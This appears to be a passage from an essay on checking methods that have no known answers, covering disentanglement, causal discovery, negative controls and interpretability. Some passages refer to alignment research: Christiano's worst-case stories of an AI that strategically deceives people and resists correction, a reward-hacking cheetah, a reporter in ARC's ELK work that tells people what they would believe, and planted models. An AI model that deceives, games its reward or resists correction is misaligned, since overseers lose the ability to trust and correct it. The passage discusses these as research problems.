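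For LUMOS, only the sensors would have a marker. An agent that has just replaced its physics would find it hard to justify leaving out so many other markers. Khosrowi argues more generally that such rules show which inferences would be valid under given assumptions, but somebody still has to find evidence for those assumptions.

### Why assumptions are unavoidable

An identifiability theorem does a similar job to a selection diagram, by stating conditions under which only one map fits the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, showed that a popular kind of method, called *disentanglement*, needs such conditions. A disentanglement method is given only pictures, which a computer has drawn from a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. It tries to describe each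 picture with a list of numbers, so that each number tracks a single factor. The hidden correspondence is between the numbers and the factors.

Take two independent factors, a and b, that both follow the same bell curve centred on zero, and mix them:

u = (a + b)/√2  v = (a − b)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, although each depends on both a and b. A program that started from u and v could produce exactly the same collection of pictures, so nobody who sees only the pictures can tell which pair the computer used. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, whether or not they follow bell curves.

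Disentanglement without labels is impossible unless a method makes assumptions about both the model and the data. Real pictures may have structure that singles out the right factors, but the method has to favour that structure and the data have to contain it.

The team also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. Method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. The internal scores they tried did not consistently show which models were good.

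To measure how well success carries over, they then compared the setting that had scored best on one data set with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed on the same data set, the best setting did at least as well as the random choice 80.7% of the time. On a different data set the figure was 59.3%, and when the measure of success changed too, it was 54.9%, not much better than a coin toss. Good settings did carry over between two closely related data sets, one a coloured version of the other. This fits the view that success carries over when the conditions behind it do, though the images were simple and the methods are now old.

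### Whether only failures count

A more sceptical view is that tests with known answers can refute a method but never support it. If a method fails on an easy case, we have little reason to trust it on a hard one, while a success shows only that the method can work. Locatello and colleagues use this second point against the common practice of fixing a list of settings in advance and then showing that one of them, with one particular seed, gives a good result. This proves that a good model exists but doesn't help anyone find it.

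In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano of ARC tests proposals for aligning AI against imagined systems that think in very simple ways, such as by simulating physics or deducing conclusions from axioms. Critics object that real neural networks don't work like that. He replies that he has not seen a proposal that works only if the AI's thinking is complex, so he doubts that a proposal that fails on simple thinking would succeed on complicated thinking.

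Failures are not always decisive, however. A tool may fail on a language model because the planting damaged the model, and a causal discovery method may fail because the test withholds the time order that real users would have. Success can also be some evidence for a method. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a hypothesis gains support when many attempts to refute it fail. But passing a test gives little support if a bad method would have passed too.

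### What one success should change

Bayes' theorem shows how much a good benchmark score should change our trust in a method. Suppose the method either finds the true map or relies on a cue found only in the benchmark, and we start with even odds between the two. We update those odds by multiplying them by the probability of the score if the method finds the true map, divided by the probability of the score if it relies on the cue.

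If both hypotheses predict success 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so neither one success nor 20 changes the odds. Twenty successes still put an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, but only for cases that contain the cue.

Now the designers remove the cue. The first hypothesis still predicts a 95% success rate, but the second predicts only 20%.

| Result | Odds multiply by | Probability that the method finds the true map |
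|---|---|---|
| Any number of successes with the cue present | 1 | 50% |
| One success without the cue | 4.75 | 83% |
| Two successes without the cue | 22.6 | 96% |
| One failure without the cue | 1/16 | 6% |

A failure changes the odds by a factor of 16, and a success by a factor of less than 5. The sceptics are right that failures are stronger evidence here, but they are wrong to give successes no weight. One success without the cue is stronger evidence than any number of successes with it. The starting odds still matter, because someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 against the method would have only 35% confidence in it after one such success.

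Designers can estimate the 20% by writing a baseline that uses only the cue and testing it with the cue removed, as Reisach and colleagues did with a baseline that sorted variables by variance.

Researchers can only remove a cue they have noticed. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the method relies on a different cue that nobody has found, and give each hypothesis a starting probability of one third. If the third hypothesis is true, the method will still succeed 95% of the time after the known cue is removed. After one success, the true map and the unknown cue each have a probability of 45%, and the known cue has 10%. Further successes can never raise the probability of the true map above 50%. In causal discovery, other cues did remain after researchers standardised the variables.

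### Asking for the worst case

A method that usually works may still be unsafe if something will search for the exceptions. Suppose a map is wrong for one state in a thousand. A check of 100 random states would miss the error about 90% of the time. But an agent that looks for the state with the highest translated reward might end up in that state, like the simulated cheetah that would earn a high reward by lying on its back.

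Christiano asks for an algorithm with no plausible story of serious failure, meaning one in which it leads to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes an algorithm, then tries to think of such a story. If he finds one, he rejects the algorithm, even if the failure might never happen in practice. By this standard, average success on a benchmark is weak evidence, because it is compatible with many such stories.

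A story can be strange, but it has to be consistent. In one story, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom, so it never has to represent the things people care about. Christiano noticed that this was impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He then considered an AI that reasons at a higher level, but still in terms unfamiliar to humans. The difficulty remained, so he kept the objection.

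He gives practical reasons for working this way. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and the results don't depend on guessing what future AI will be like. He puts the chance of finding a strategy that survives this process at 25–50%.

Many people tell Christiano that the task is impossible because every algorithm must fail under some conditions. The disentanglement theorem supports them for maps learned from unlabelled data, since the same data could always have come from factors that the method has mixed up. Christiano lets himself add an assumption about the world and discard the stories of failure that violate it. His worst-case standard therefore also needs a list of assumptions, but it requires that the method never fail seriously while they hold. If no algorithm can meet even that standard, he hopes to learn which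 simple case makes them all fail.

He doesn't think theory can replace experiments. He expects, at best, convincing arguments backed by years of failed attempts to find a flaw, and he thinks experiments could still reveal unforeseen failures.

This standard makes sense for an AI that will act on a translated goal, but it would be too strict for a bilingual dictionary, which can be useful even with one word in five wrong.

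### Testing the assumptions

Users will want to check the new map itself. It can be wrong because no right map exists, the right map doesn't have the best internal score, several maps share the best score, or the search missed the best-scoring map. Some checks can expose these problems without the true map.

One way to check a method without known answers is to look for contradictions between its outputs. Faller and colleagues run a causal discovery program several times on the same data, each time with a different subset of the variables. In their example, the program outputs that X causes Y when given one additional variable, and that Y causes X when given a different one instead. At least one answer must be wrong. Checking the program on different rows of the data, as statisticians usually do, would not have revealed this.

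If a program's assumptions hold for every subset of the variables, its answers for those subsets will provably be compatible, given enough data. A contradiction therefore points to a false assumption or too little data. In tests, programs whose answers contradicted each other more also tended to get more causal arrows wrong. But compatible answers can still be wrong. For example, one program orders the variables by a simple rule, draws an arrow between every pair, and adds a possible hidden common cause for each pair. Its answers never contradict each other because they don't specify the size of any effect.

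A biologist could use the same idea with three data sets, A, B and C, whose cells each form a line. Following the alignments from A to B and then to C should lead to the same cells as following the alignment directly from A to C. If each of the three alignments is independently equally likely to be right or reversed, there are eight equally likely combinations. The two routes agree in the four combinations where none or two of the alignments are reversed. Passing the check therefore raises the chance that all three are right from 1 in 8 to only 1 in 4.

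### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a run on input that has no right answer, or with a deliberately wrong reference. It can show whether a method would report a match regardless of what it was given.

Medical researchers use known cases to detect bias. Suppose people who take a vitamin have fewer heart attacks. A researcher could repeat the analysis with car accidents, which the vitamin can't prevent. If the people who take it also have fewer accidents, they may be more careful, and that could explain some of the apparent benefit to the heart.

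Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, give two conditions for a good control of this kind. The treatment must have no effect on the control outcome, and the same sources of bias must affect both the control outcome and the outcome being studied. Nobody can verify the second condition. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% gave a reason to think this condition held.

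For a correspondence, the first condition means that no correct match exists, and the second means that a false match is as easy to find as in the real case. Scrambling the signs on the Indus seals failed the second condition, so replacing Tamil with Japanese was the better control.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many comparisons they made, to show how easily this produces false results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how many tools for interpreting neural networks similarly produce plausible explanations even when a network's weights are random. It recommends running a tool on random networks as well as the trained one. The chance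 that the trained network's result would beat those of 20 random networks by luck alone is 1 in 21.

The paper calls this a low bar. A tool that passes has probably responded to something the network learned, but may have misidentified it. Bots and colleagues add that a control can show no sign of bias because there are too few data, because two biases cancel out, or because the control lacks a bias that affects the real case. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that a control can also falsely suggest a bias in the real case if that bias affects only the control.

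A method that always reports failure would pass every negative control, so users also need a positive control. They can scramble a noisy copy of their own data and check whether the method matches it to the original. If it doesn't, they have little reason to trust it on the harder problem, but even if it does, they still don't know whether it can handle the differences between two instruments or two languages.

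### Searching for rival maps

If several maps score equally well, a high score is little reason to believe any one of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every part of it. Many parts could compute the function perfectly on their own, and each had several valid interpretations.

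The researchers also tried to match the network with two different algorithms for the same function. For each algorithm, they changed a variable, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. Someone who had found only one of these matches would have had a perfect score and no hint of the others.

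A complete search like this is possible only for very small systems. In larger ones, finding a rival proves that more than one map fits the evidence, but not finding one may only mean the search was too limited. Users can sometimes do better by looking for symmetries, as SONATA does, or by counting possible rivals, as Shannon did with the unicity distance.

Choosing the simplest map won't always leave only one candidate, because maps related by a symmetry can be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. This may be all a user needs. In the ring with a fifth state, for example, both possible maps placed a reward on state 3 correctly. But if the true map has a poor internal score, it won't be in the set, and agreement among the maps in the set could be misleading.

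### Using a few known matches

Testing against known matches is the only one of these checks that compares the map with the truth. A user fits the map without a few of the known pairs, then checks whether it gets them right. This can reveal a false assumption, a symmetry or a failed search. If the pairs are a random sample of the states, the sampling argument also applies within the new case. If the map got all 20 of 20 such pairs right, the user could conclude with 95% confidence that it is wrong for at most about 14% of the states.

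Known pairs are rarely a random sample. Scholars can match some Iberian names because a Roman clerk happened to write them down, and a joint assay may include only some of the cell types. Even a random sample can miss the states that matter. Suppose a user has found two rival maps that differ on only two of 100 states. Twenty randomly chosen pairs would miss both states 64% of the time, but a single pair chosen from those two states would show which rival is wrong. So it makes sense to search for rivals first, then spend money on the pairs that would distinguish them.

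For an AI's goals, nobody may be able to supply the known pairs that would distinguish a correct method from an incorrect one. ARC's "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a similar problem with two reporters, one that answers with what the AI knows and one that answers with what a person would believe. Their answers differ only on scenes that people misjudge, so people can't tell the reporters apart by checking the answers against their own judgments.
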